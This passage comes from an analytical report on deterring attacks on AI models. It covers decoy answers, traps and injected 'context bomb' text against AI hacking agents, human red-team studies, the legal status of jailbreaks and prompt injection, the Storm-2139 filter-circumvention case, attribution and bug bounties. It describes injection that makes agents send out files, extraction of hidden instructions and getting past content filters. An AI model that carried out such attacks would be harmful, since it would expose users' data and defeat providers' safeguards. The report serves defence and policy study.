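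Decoys could seriously disrupt an automated search like the UK AI Security Institute's, which relied on learning whether the classifier had blocked each query. If some blocked queries returned a plausible answer instead, the search would count them as progress and continue in the wrong direction, at least until the attacker added a way to check answers.

Checking whether an apparent success is real or a decoy takes time. If one in ten is real and each takes two hours to check, an attacker will need 20 hours on average to find a real one. An attacker who can't check may spend weeks following bad instructions. Novices, who are the attackers in Clymer and colleagues' risk calculation, are the least able to check. Decoys should work less well for malware, since an attacker can run the program and see whether it works.

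Decoy answers might also deter people who never receive one. Once people know that a model fakes some of its answers to forbidden questions, they have less reason to trust any of them, including the real ones. But the same doubt could affect honest users. In the earlier base-rate example, sending decoys to every flagged account would give about 10,000 honest people false information with no sign that anything was wrong. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose can look elsewhere after a refusal, but might act on a decoy.

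Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 caused an outcry even though it only made some answers less helpful. Decoy answers, which are deliberately false, would be worse. A good-faith tester might report a jailbreak that never worked, or publish a study full of them, which would make the provider's safeguards look weaker than they are. Decoys seem defensible only when the provider has much stronger evidence than a classifier's flag and the subject is one where a wrong answer can't hurt anyone.

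### When the intruder is an agent

Some attackers now use AI agents to break into computer systems. These break-ins differ from jailbreaks, but some of the best experiments on traps study them, because researchers can run the same agent hundreds of times with and without a trap.

An early attempt to find such agents used a honeypot, a decoy system that exists only to attract intruders. reworr r and Dmitrii Volkov, working with Palisade Research, set up deliberately vulnerable servers containing text meant to make an AI agent reveal itself. Kamlovskaya's *Autonomous AI hacking agents* reports that the servers recorded over 8 million attempts in three months, of which eight might have come from AI agents. The project began in 2024, and the threat has since grown. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes luring hostile agents into an isolated copy of a system, cites an October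 2026 Microsoft report on a state-backed campaign that used an AI penetration-testing system.

Other researchers tried to stop the agents as well as detect them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, which sets up decoy services and uses prompt injections to misdirect the attacking agent. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) hid valuable assets and set traps that exploit weaknesses in language models. These defences protected all eleven test machines, although the attacking agents had no instructions for recognising traps.

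Experiments like these can overstate the effect of traps. A defender who installs traps may also repair a weakness, and the repair alone might have stopped the attack. *Optional Traps* (2026) warns that few studies compare a system with traps to one with the same repairs but no traps.

Tracebit, a company that sells honeytokens under the name "canaries", ran larger tests in a simulated corporate account on Amazon's cloud. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, summarises the first test, in which ten models made 951 attempts. The attempts that gained full administrator control took 14 minutes on average. In 95.9% of these, a honeytoken raised an alarm before the first critical action, by a median of eight minutes. That is good detection, but it leaves little time to respond if the person on call is asleep.

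Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) added a short piece of text to a decoy secret. The text touches on a subject that the attacking model's safeguards block, such as dangerous biology for American models or Chinese political taboos for Chinese ones. An agent that reads the secret often refuses to continue, or its provider cuts it off. Across five models and 152 runs, the share of runs that reached administrator control fell from 57% to 5%, and the share that completed any attack fell from 91% to 15%. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) introduced the finding with "This seems to work".

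The method depends on safeguards that an attacker may be able to remove, and Tracebit hasn't tested uncensored models. Tracebit has also published the strings so that others can use them, which lets attackers filter them out. The text can also stop the defender's own agents if they read the decoy during legitimate work, so Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the defender doesn't use. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to resist injected text, which weakens traps that rely on it.

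In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested nine traps that mostly waste an agent's time or mislead it. The real vulnerabilities stayed the same throughout, so repairs can't explain the results. Agents reached at least one of the attacker's objectives in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary honeytokens alone, and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine traps added. Traps that only raise an alarm did almost nothing to stop the agents during a two-hour run with nobody responding.

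One trap gave an agent encrypted files to crack. It raised GLM 5.3's average time to reach its first objective from four minutes to 31, but the model succeeded in all ten runs with or without the trap. Across the six models with complete records, the combined traps raised average spending per objective from $1.33 to $31.10. Even the higher price is small for a criminal who expects a ransom, and someone using a stolen API key doesn't pay it. The traps also had less effect on stronger models. Astra still reached an objective in eight of its ten runs against all nine traps.

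The most striking trap was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Four of the models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in two of 40 with it. Some read the report and stopped early, leaving vulnerable targets untouched. This was the closest the tests came to deterrence, because the agents held back based on what they believed about the target. But the operator of an agent that gives up can start another run with instructions to ignore such reports. Tracebit sells these products and expects models to learn about the traps from its research, so independent tests on newer models would be valuable.

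### Telling people that decoys may be present

The best evidence on human attackers comes from the Tularosa Study. Its original design paper, *The Tularosa Study* (2019), calls it the largest of its kind on professional red teamers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 of the participants. Each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network with 50 real computers. About half of these copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but couldn't be broken into. The researchers also told about half the participants, "There may be deception on the network." They assigned the decoys and the warning at random, so some participants got both, some got one and some got neither.

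Measures of progress included how often people attacked real machines through EternalBlue, a well-known Windows flaw that the researchers had left unpatched, and how many successful break-ins people reported.

| Condition | Participants | Average EternalBlue alerts on real machines | Average break-ins reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| Warning only | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
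| Decoys only | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Decoys slowed people down, and decoys with a warning slowed them most. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, but one person who received it on a network without decoys complained that the network "was filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day on false leads.

The warning didn't make people more careful at first. Warned participants touched a decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with about 21 minutes for those who faced decoys without a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned group went looking for the deception. Later, only half as many warned participants as unwarned ones tried to log in to a decoy. One warned participant wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." In an earlier pilot study, participants who were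 told specifically to expect decoy systems started more slowly. A vague warning may therefore work partly as a challenge, and hobbyists who attack language models for fun could react the same way.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared the groups on many measures and left out the comparisons that weren't significant to save space. Several of the results they report only just pass the usual threshold for significance. The general pattern is more convincing than any single result, because decoys slowed people at nearly every stage of the attack.

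The study's main limitation as evidence about deterrence is that participants had no good reason to leave. They had a contract to attack this network for a day, faced no consequences if a decoy caught them, and had no easier network to attack instead. The study can show that a warned attacker gets less done in a day. Outside the study, an attacker who reads the same warning might give up, choose another target, or continue because they enjoy the challenge.

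### Warning an AI attacker

In some runs of its first study, Tracebit told the attacking models that they might face deception. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that this warning made them significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* notes that they still set off honeytokens. Cox thinks defenders can't use the warning's effect because the attacker writes the agent's instructions. The fake report in Tracebit's later study suggests that defenders can, since an agent also believes some of what it reads during an attack.

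*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by the security company Horizon3.ai, points in the other direction. It compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human red teamers. The researchers showed each model 174 snapshots of files, logs and similar material, and asked which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. According to the summary in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026), the models chose the bait about 78% of the time and the humans about 37%. When a model had already called an item suspicious in its reasoning, it still went after that item about 73% of the time.

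The decoys also failed to distract the models, which tended to go after both the decoy and the real weakness beside it. People who spend time on a decoy often miss the real weakness. This difference makes sense if an agent can easily investigate every lead, while a person has to choose one.

hrbrmstr sees a conflict with Tracebit's result and suggests finding out which differences in setting, wording or technique explain it. One obvious difference is that Horizon3.ai's models answered a single question with no tools or memory, while Tracebit's could act, fail and change their plans. A model that names a trap and attacks it on paper might behave differently during a real intrusion. If so, Tracebit's version is closer to what a defender would face.

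Detailed knowledge is much more useful to an attacker than a general warning. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested three open-weight models on networks that contained honeypots, real services or both. Without help, the models correctly identified 19% of the honeypots. When given known signs of honeypots and an explanation of what they meant, the models identified 97% and mistook the one real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. The models saw almost the same evidence in both cases, so the guidance mainly helped them interpret it.

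These were common honeypots whose signs researchers had already published. A decoy the defender has just built might be much harder to spot. But Tracebit expects attacking agents to get better at noticing decoys that don't fit their surroundings, such as a credential that nobody has used for six months.

### Announce the traps or keep them secret?

A defender can announce that traps exist without revealing what they look like. The experiments support this approach fairly well. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that decoys impeded people most when they knew about the decoys in general terms, and Cordeiro and colleagues showed that a decoy helps little once an attacker can recognise it. Keeping the traps completely secret would also give up any deterrent effect that announcing them might have.

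OpenAI has recommended honeytokens for a similar reason. According to Tracebit's newsletter, OpenAI argued at the 2026 Black Hat security conference that an agent will have to hesitate if it can't tell whether a stolen credential is genuine, and that this uncertainty "ultimately slows down an attacker".

Announcing traps that don't exist takes even less effort, but the Tularosa results give little reason to rely on such a bluff. Attackers also share what they learn, and once several people have searched for the traps and found nothing, nobody will believe the next announcement. Real traps need upkeep because attackers share details of those too. If a jailbreaker posts a canary prompt's marker or the name of a fake tool, the developer should replace it. Replacing a random string is easy, but replacing a convincing set of company files takes more work.

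Some traps need secrecy more than others. A list of approved bank accounts still works if the attacker knows about it, unless one of the accounts is theirs. A fake key doesn't work on anyone who recognises it as fake. Decoy answers cause problems whether or not the provider discloses them. Disclosure gives honest users a reason to distrust the provider, while secrecy means deceiving them without warning.

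Announcing the decoys to the right people is also hard. A notice on a provider's website won't reach an attacker who plants injected text for any agent that happens to read it. A jailbreaker with an account is easier to reach, since the provider can show the notice after the first flag. Good-faith testers should see the notice too, because a tester who finds a key and doesn't know about decoys may try it once to confirm the flaw, which looks exactly like theft.

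All these experiments with warnings involve people or agents breaking into networks. There seems to be no comparable evidence on people who jailbreak models or plant injections, and none on what any attacker does the day after seeing a warning. A provider could collect some fairly easily by choosing at random which newly flagged accounts see a notice about traps, then counting later attempts by each group, including attempts from linked accounts.

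To test whether traps discourage injections, a company with many public agents could announce traps on half of them and count the malicious text that each half encounters before and after the announcement. If attacks decreased on the half with announced traps and increased by the same amount on the other half, the traps would have moved the attackers without discouraging them.

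## What can the law threaten, and can attackers be identified?

A honeytoken can record the address where a hijacked agent tried to send a stolen key. Punishing the attacker also requires linking that address to a person and showing that the person broke a contract or a law. It is usually easier to show that an attacker broke the law if they stole a password or lied to get access than if they only worded a prompt cleverly.

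### What users agree to

Companies accept Microsoft's customer agreement before they use its AI services. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing against the Storm-2139 network, quotes the main restrictions. Customers must not "reverse engineer, decompile, or disassemble" a product, or "work around any technical limitations" in it. A separate code of conduct forbids making sexually explicit images, among other things. Under that code, business customers must also test their applications thoroughly for undesirable behaviour. A shop must therefore look for ways its chatbot can fail, but the quoted clauses don't make clear how aggressively it can test the model before the testing becomes a breach.

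Other providers have similar rules. In 2025, OpenAI's terms forbade users from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbade jailbreaking without the company's prior permission.

A provider that discovers a breach of its terms can close the account at almost no cost. It can also sue for damages, but then it has to show what it lost. If a hobbyist pays for $2 of computing and gets a model to write a forbidden story, the provider's loss is hard to measure and its legal fees will be far larger. A court order to stop may be more useful than damages, especially against a company that would face penalties for ignoring it.

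Contracts also bind only people who accept them. Microsoft quotes its terms at length in the Storm-2139 complaint, but none of its seven claims is for breach of contract, probably because the defendants got in with other people's keys and it would be hard to prove that they had agreed to the terms. Microsoft claimed breach of contract in a 2026 suit against sellers of fraudulent software certificates. According to internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026), those defendants had opened more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts themselves.

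An injector who posts text on a web page usually has no contract with the agent's provider either. But the business that runs the agent does have one, and Microsoft's agreement makes each customer responsible for what its users do. The provider can therefore put pressure on a shop whose visitors keep attacking its chatbot, even if it can't identify the visitors.

### Is a jailbreak unauthorised access?

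The main American anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) breaks a typical claim into three elements: the defendant accessed a protected computer, did so without authorisation or beyond their authorisation, and obtained information from it. Almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. Penalties range from fines to 20 years in prison. A company can also sue, typically by showing that it lost at least $5,000 within a year. Microsoft counts the cost of its investigation towards that sum.

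The hard part is deciding what "authorisation" means. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Albert, Penney, Siva Kumar and Schneier, 2020) describes how American courts disagreed about it. Under a broad reading, an employee who downloads company files against company policy has exceeded their authorisation. Under a narrow one, they have exceeded it only if they got around a technological barrier to reach information that was off limits to them. Under the broad reading, a jailbreaker who violates a provider's terms might be committing a federal crime.

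The Supreme Court moved towards the narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Court held that he didn't violate the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database, even if his reason for searching it was improper. It compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down for a given part of a computer. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) cites the decision to argue that people who use the paper's tool for changing YouTube's recommendations can't be liable under the CFAA, since anyone can visit YouTube.

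A jailbreaker with a valid account seems to be in a similar position to the police officer, because they have permission to send prompts to the model and misuse it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that it "seems a stretch" to call this hacking, since the user asks questions without bypassing a code restriction or faking a password. If the user then breaks into someone else's website with the model's answer, the break-in might violate the CFAA, but sending the prompt still wouldn't.

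The best argument on the other side is that a safeguard classifier is code, so someone who disguises a request to get past it has bypassed a restriction written in code. Whether that counts as unauthorised access may depend on what the restriction protects. A jailbreak that extracts another customer's conversation or a developer's hidden instructions looks more like unauthorised access than one that produces a recipe for malware, because the model composes the recipe on request rather than retrieving it from a file the user was forbidden to open. *Van Buren* also left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorised, or whether contracts and policies can too.

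A ban could increase the legal risk for someone who returns. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it by letter to stop. A provider could cheaply send such a letter to the email address on a banned account. The letter might worry someone who uses their real name, but would hardly worry someone who opened the account with a stolen card.

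Indirect prompt injection fits the CFAA better than jailbreaking does. An injector who makes a stranger's agent forward the stranger's files has obtained information they never had permission to see. A court would probably see the agent as the injector's instrument, even if a defence lawyer argued that the injector never logged in to anything and that the user had allowed the agent to read web pages and send email. Someone who emails a malicious attachment doesn't log in either.

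Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence for this basic offence is two years in prison. A person needs consent for access "of the kind in question". In 1999 the House of Lords held that the act covered an American Express employee who was allowed to open some customers' accounts but opened others. A prosecutor could therefore argue that a provider consents to ordinary prompts but not to those that get past its safeguards. The jailbreaker could answer that any prompt reaches the same model in the same way. Clear terms of use, or a warning after flagged activity, would help prove that the person knew they had no consent.

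### What counts as breaking a lock

Section 1201 of the American copyright statute forbids people to circumvent technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include software. It also forbids them to make or sell tools designed for the purpose. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act, without proof of what the owner lost. Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts of circumvention by Storm-2139:

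```
lowest award  = 2,500 × $200   = $500,000
highest award = 2,500 × $2,500 = $6.25 million
```

The Copyright Office doesn't think Section 1201 applies to jailbreak prompts. If it did, these sums would frighten most hobbyists. Every three years, the office considers requests for exemptions. In 2024 it rejected AI researchers' request for one to cover testing whether models are trustworthy, largely because it thought they didn't need it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which welcomed the reasoning, the office concluded that three common techniques don't violate Section 1201 on their own: using jailbreak prompts or prompt injections, opening new accounts after a ban, and getting around rate limits.

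The decision helps attackers as well as researchers, because it depends on the technique, not the motive. It doesn't protect either group from other laws. Breaking encryption can still violate Section 1201, and a court could disagree with the office about the techniques it cleared.

A federal judge in New York has since drawn a similar line. Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which tells automated programs which pages to leave alone. In December 2025, the judge ruled that collecting pages in defiance of this file doesn't violate the law against circumvention, according to Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. A program can ignore the file, so it resembles a notice on a door more than a lock. An instruction that tells a model to keep something secret also looks like a notice. A classifier that blocks answers is closer to a lock, and an API key is closer still.

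Microsoft's complaint accuses Storm-2139 of getting past both kinds of barrier, by using stolen keys to reach protected software and by circumventing the content filters. After the Copyright Office's decision, the claim about the keys looks considerably stronger than the one about the filters. The table shows roughly how the American rules apply to different conduct.

| Conduct | Breach of contract | CFAA | Section 1201 |
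|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a refused prompt on one's own account | Often | Doubtful since *Van Buren* | Not on its own, according to the Copyright Office |
| Opening a new account after a ban | Often | Unclear, but stronger after a written demand to stay away | Not on its own, according to the Copyright Office |
| Using a stolen API key | Only if the thief accepted the terms | Strong case | Arguable |
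| Selling tools built to use stolen keys | Only if the seller accepted the terms | Strong if the seller also used the keys | Arguable |
| Planting text that makes an agent send out its user's files | Usually no contract | Plausible | Doubtful |

### OpenEvidence and its rivals

A series of lawsuits over medical AI might have settled some of these questions. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a system that answers doctors' questions, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks to learn how the product worked and copy it. Pathway had allegedly typed the prompts itself, so these were closer to jailbreaks than to instructions hidden for someone else's agent. According to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*, a request for the system's hidden instructions sometimes followed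 an ordinary medical question.

OpenEvidence's lawsuit alleged hacking, circumvention, breach of contract, unfair competition and theft of trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that lawyers and law professors found the trade secret claim the most interesting. Such claims appeal to plaintiffs partly because they can lead to injunctions and potentially large damages.

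Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret and that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites. Pathway also said it had never obtained the hidden instructions and was only comparing products, as competitors normally do. JD Supra describes a further defence, that prompting a system through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

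Reverse engineering is a serious defence because American trade-secret law allows it, but the same law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to learn a secret. If Pathway had used a doctor's credentials without permission, that could have hurt its case more than any prompt it entered afterwards. In a suit against Doximity, another rival, OpenEvidence similarly accused senior Doximity executives of posing as physicians.

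None of these cases reached trial. After Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence had also sued Veracity Health for breaking its terms of service to get information from the product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the two companies settled about a week later. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence and Doximity, which had sued each other, settled in October 2026.

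The cases settled without a verdict on whether extracting hidden instructions is illegal. The lawsuits may still deter some corporate probing, since Doximity spent more than a year in court and had to answer public accusations of espionage. A company with offices, investors and a reputation has good reasons to avoid that even if it expects to win. But a company could also threaten such a suit to stop a rival from fairly comparing their products.

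### Microsoft against Storm-2139

Storm-2139's business depended on stolen API keys. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make forbidden images. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the group got all the keys.

Members had built an image-making program that people with little technical skill could use, and an intermediary server that attached stolen keys to users' requests. The program tried to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting prompts to make them safer. It also showed when the content filter had rejected a prompt, which Microsoft says helped the group work out how to get past the company's safeguards. The group produced thousands of harmful images. At least one member also seems to have had stolen Google credentials.

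Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys. It believed the group would otherwise have kept using them after September 2024, and would probably start again if it got new ones. In December, the company sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It argued that the court had jurisdiction over defendants abroad partly because they had used web addresses ending in .org and .net, which companies in Virginia administer, and had sent images to a server there.

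The judge let Microsoft seize a website that was important to the operation, and the case became public in January 2025. Members of the group then discussed the suit in channels that Microsoft was monitoring, and guessed at who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members also emailed the lawyers to blame other members. One sender claimed that a server run by the group had more than 3,500 users, but he or she was trying to shift the blame, so the claim isn't very reliable.

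In February 2025, Microsoft named Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam as defendants. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reported the names the same day. The names appear in a complaint, which contains allegations rather than court findings. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but didn't name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason, but kept the right to refile them. At the time, it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign law enforcement.

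The suit also targeted seven users. Four had allegedly made harmful images. The other three appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. They had used the stolen access but didn't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Customers of such services may not realise that paying for someone else's key can get them sued even if their prompts are harmless.

Microsoft described the members' reaction as evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact". The messages suggest that some members were frightened and no longer trusted one another, which could make it harder to run a business together. But they don't show that anyone stopped attacking AI services. Microsoft had also cancelled the stolen keys months before it sued, so the lawsuit can't have ended their use.

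Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's legal actions with entries up to June 2026, reports no arrests or sentences in the Storm-2139 case. The table compares this case with those against some other groups Microsoft has taken to court.

| Operation | Court-ordered seizure | Reported aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139, sold access to AI services through stolen keys | December 2024 | Lost its domains; no arrests listed |
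| RaccoonO365, sold kits for stealing passwords | September 2025 | Arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 |
| Fake ONNX, sold kits for taking over accounts | November 2024 | Prison terms of two to three years in Egypt in February 2026 |
| Nylon Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group | December 2021 | Further seizures under a court-appointed monitor until June 2025 |

The arrests and prison terms show that people outside the United States aren't always safe from prosecution. But those outcomes depended on local police and courts, so it is difficult to predict what will happen to Storm-2139's named defendants, who appear to live in four places. Investigators may also be working on the case without saying so.

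### From an account to a person

Investigators can identify attackers by comparing payment cards, network addresses, devices, writing habits and working hours. Each clue may point to an account, a pseudonym, a person or an employer, and an investigator can be sure of one of these without knowing the others. A payment card might link 20 accounts with near certainty but identify only the person it was stolen from.

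Weak clues also produce many false matches when there are a lot of candidates. Suppose one of 10,000 new accounts belongs to a prober whom the provider has just banned. The prober's writing habits would match with 80% probability, compared with 1% for anyone else's, which multiplies the odds by 80. Their working hours would match with 90% probability, compared with 20% for others, which multiplies the odds by 4.5. If an account matches on both counts, the odds that it is the prober's are

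```
(1 ÷ 9,999) × 80 × 4.5 ≈ 0.036, a probability of about 3.5%
```

This is because about 20 innocent accounts would also match both clues. Now suppose the account also shares a device identifier with the banned one. If that happens with 60% probability for the prober and 1 in 5,000 for anyone else, it multiplies the odds by another 3,000:

```
(1 ÷ 9,999) × 80 × 4.5 × 3,000 ≈ 108, a probability of about 99%
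```

The calculation treats the clues as independent and genuine. But people who learned to jailbreak on the same forum may write alike and live in similar time zones, and a careful attacker can imitate someone else or work at unusual hours.

How much certainty a provider needs depends on what it plans to do. 99% certainty would be enough for most providers to ban the account, and for many civil claims, which usually have to be shown to be more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person was at the keyboard.

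Attackers often supply the best evidence themselves, and one old account can undo years of careful anonymity. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft linked online aliases to code repositories, websites and servers that the aliases' owners controlled. A user in an online discussion wrote that one member's first name had appeared on code-sharing sites. A later post linked to a professional profile under that name.

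Filing a lawsuit can help identify attackers. A company can sue an unnamed defendant as "John Doe" and then, with the court's permission, use a process called discovery to demand records from the businesses that hosted the attacker's website, registered its domain name or processed its payments. Microsoft says that discovery and its own investigation produced the names in its amended complaint. Discovery works best when those businesses know who their customers are and are in a country where the court's orders can be enforced. A host that accepts cryptocurrency and asks for no identity documents will have little to hand over.

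An attacker who plants a prompt injection leaves fewer traces with the model's provider but more elsewhere. The attacker had to upload the malicious text to a website, post it as a review or send it by email, and the company that hosts it may have kept a record. If the text tells an agent to send files, it also has to include an address where the attacker can collect them. That address is often the best lead, because the attacker can't hide it from the agent and still receive the files. But it may belong to a free email account or to another victim's hacked server. An injection that only tells an agent to insult its user has no such address, so the investigator has to trace how the text was posted or sent.

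### What being named leads to

Reports from AI companies usually name groups, companies or countries, and rarely individuals. The Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reports described earlier point to APT31, UNC2814, probable ShinyHunters affiliates, Chinese AI laboratories and Chinese law enforcement. Google uses the prefix "UNC" for related activity that its analysts haven't tied to an established group. Readers can rarely check these attributions, because companies withhold evidence that would help attackers hide better.

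There is not much evidence that being named has lasting consequences. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot again seven months after it first named them.

APT31's history gives little reason to expect more from naming people. In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged seven Chinese men whom it linked to the group, and the American and British governments imposed sanctions. The charges didn't end the group's work, as Google later caught APT31 using Gemini to plan tests against American targets. They could still have affected the seven men personally, who may have left the group by then or may avoid travelling to countries that could extradite them.

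### Whom the threat reaches

The law probably has most influence over people and companies that have assets, are within reach of a court and use their own names. A programmer in Illinois could lose savings and a job, and may have to pay a lawyer even if the case collapses. No one has directly measured how many malicious probers in this group have stopped because of the legal threat. The same threat can frighten honest researchers, who tend to work under their own names and often have legal advisers to satisfy.

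Anonymous hobbyists have much less to fear. Suppose 10,000 of them jailbreak a model in a year, and the provider identifies and sues five, each of whom loses $40,000. The expected cost is $20 per hobbyist, the same as a cheap replacement account in the earlier invented example. Publicity could make the risk feel greater for a while. But since the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, a provider would probably gain more from making bans hard to evade than from suing a few more people. Hobbyists who use their own accounts also have fairly good grounds, based on the Copyright Office's decision and *Van Buren*, to think a court would side with them.

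Criminals abroad face a small chance of arrest, but a court can damage their business even if they are never caught. The clearest evidence comes from Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft seized the group's websites under a court order in December 2023 and saw sign-up traffic immediately fall by about 60%. This is one of the few figures that show a fall in attackers' activity after legal action. The fall probably reflects lost capacity more than fear of punishment, since the websites were gone, and the figure covers only the period just after the seizure.

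Seizing websites might work less well against resellers of jailbroken models, who need only a website, some keys and a jailbreak to start again. Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139 had been public for about 19 months when ThreatDown analysed Kriminal.ai in August 2026. The suit clearly hadn't deterred everyone, though there might have been more such services without it. A better test would be to track the customers of a seized service and count how many start using another within a month.

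State-backed groups have the least to fear from a foreign court, since their own government employs or protects them. Nylon Typhoon kept building infrastructure after the first seizure, and Microsoft could still take down new infrastructure more than three years later. Repeated seizures add to a group's expenses, and each one can interrupt an operation. A government could respond more harshly through sanctions or diplomacy, but it is unlikely to do so over a jailbreak unless the model's answers help with something much more serious.

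## Do bug bounties turn attackers into reporters?

A lawsuit works only if someone can identify the attacker. A bug bounty instead encourages people to come forward by giving them a legal way to earn money from a suitable jailbreak. Software companies have paid bounties for years, and AI companies now pay for some jailbreaks and prompt injections. These programmes bring in plenty of reports, but it is hard to tell how many come from people who would otherwise have attacked the model.

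### How a bounty works

The provider publishes rules on what testers may do and a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. A tester who finds a flaw sends proof, usually the steps to reproduce it. Staff then check whether the flaw is real, new and serious. The provider normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays more for worse ones. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to handle submissions.

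OpenAI's programme for biological jailbreaks is stricter than most. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement, then look for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety tests. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme ongoing and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It may also pay smaller amounts for partial success.

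Providers insist on proof because people can be wrong about what they have found. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

### What else a finder could do with a jailbreak

Someone with a working jailbreak can report it, use it, sell it, post it for fame or keep quiet. CyberExperts' *OpenAI’s Six-Figure Bug Bounty* makes a similar point about software flaws, for which brokers also pay. Roughly, the finder will report the jailbreak if

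```
chance of payment × reward + value of credit - effort of reporting
    > value of the best alternative - expected penalty
```

Suppose a provider offers $25,000 for reporting a jailbreak, and the finder thinks they have a 40% chance of being paid. Public credit is worth $1,000 to them, and writing the report takes $1,000 of their time. The expected value of reporting is $10,000. They could instead sell the jailbreak to 300 people at $50 each, with a 10% chance of a penalty that costs them $20,000. The expected value of selling is $13,000, so they sell.

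| Change to the invented example | Value of reporting | Value of selling |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Reward rises to $50,000 | $20,000 | $13,000 |
| Chance of payment rises to 60% | $15,000 | $13,000 |
| Chance of a penalty rises to 30% | $10,000 | $9,000 |

Any one of these changes is enough. Paying bounties more reliably costs the provider less than doubling them, and it mostly requires clear rules and quick decisions.

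Someone who finds a jailbreak can both sell it and report it, because selling it doesn't use it up. They might sell it for two months and report it when sales slow down, in which case the bounty is just a bonus. A provider could discourage this by searching its logs for the jailbreak and paying less if other accounts have already used it.

The comparison also differs by type of finder. The hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted fun and recognition, which a provider can supply cheaply with a good puzzle and a list of winners. But a non-disclosure agreement may forbid the public post that would have earned them recognition. Academics have the same problem if they can't publish. Money matters more to professional testers, but most of them would probably have worked legally without a bounty.

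A reseller of jailbroken access has more to give up. In the earlier example, 500 customers brought in about $6,500 a month, so a $50,000 reward is worth less than eight months of revenue. The reseller would also have to give OpenAI a name. Criminals who expect a ransom have even less reason to report, and a state-backed group would lose a useful tool by reporting it. Bounties therefore seem most likely to convert skilled people who haven't yet committed to a criminal business.

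### What testers broke and what they didn't

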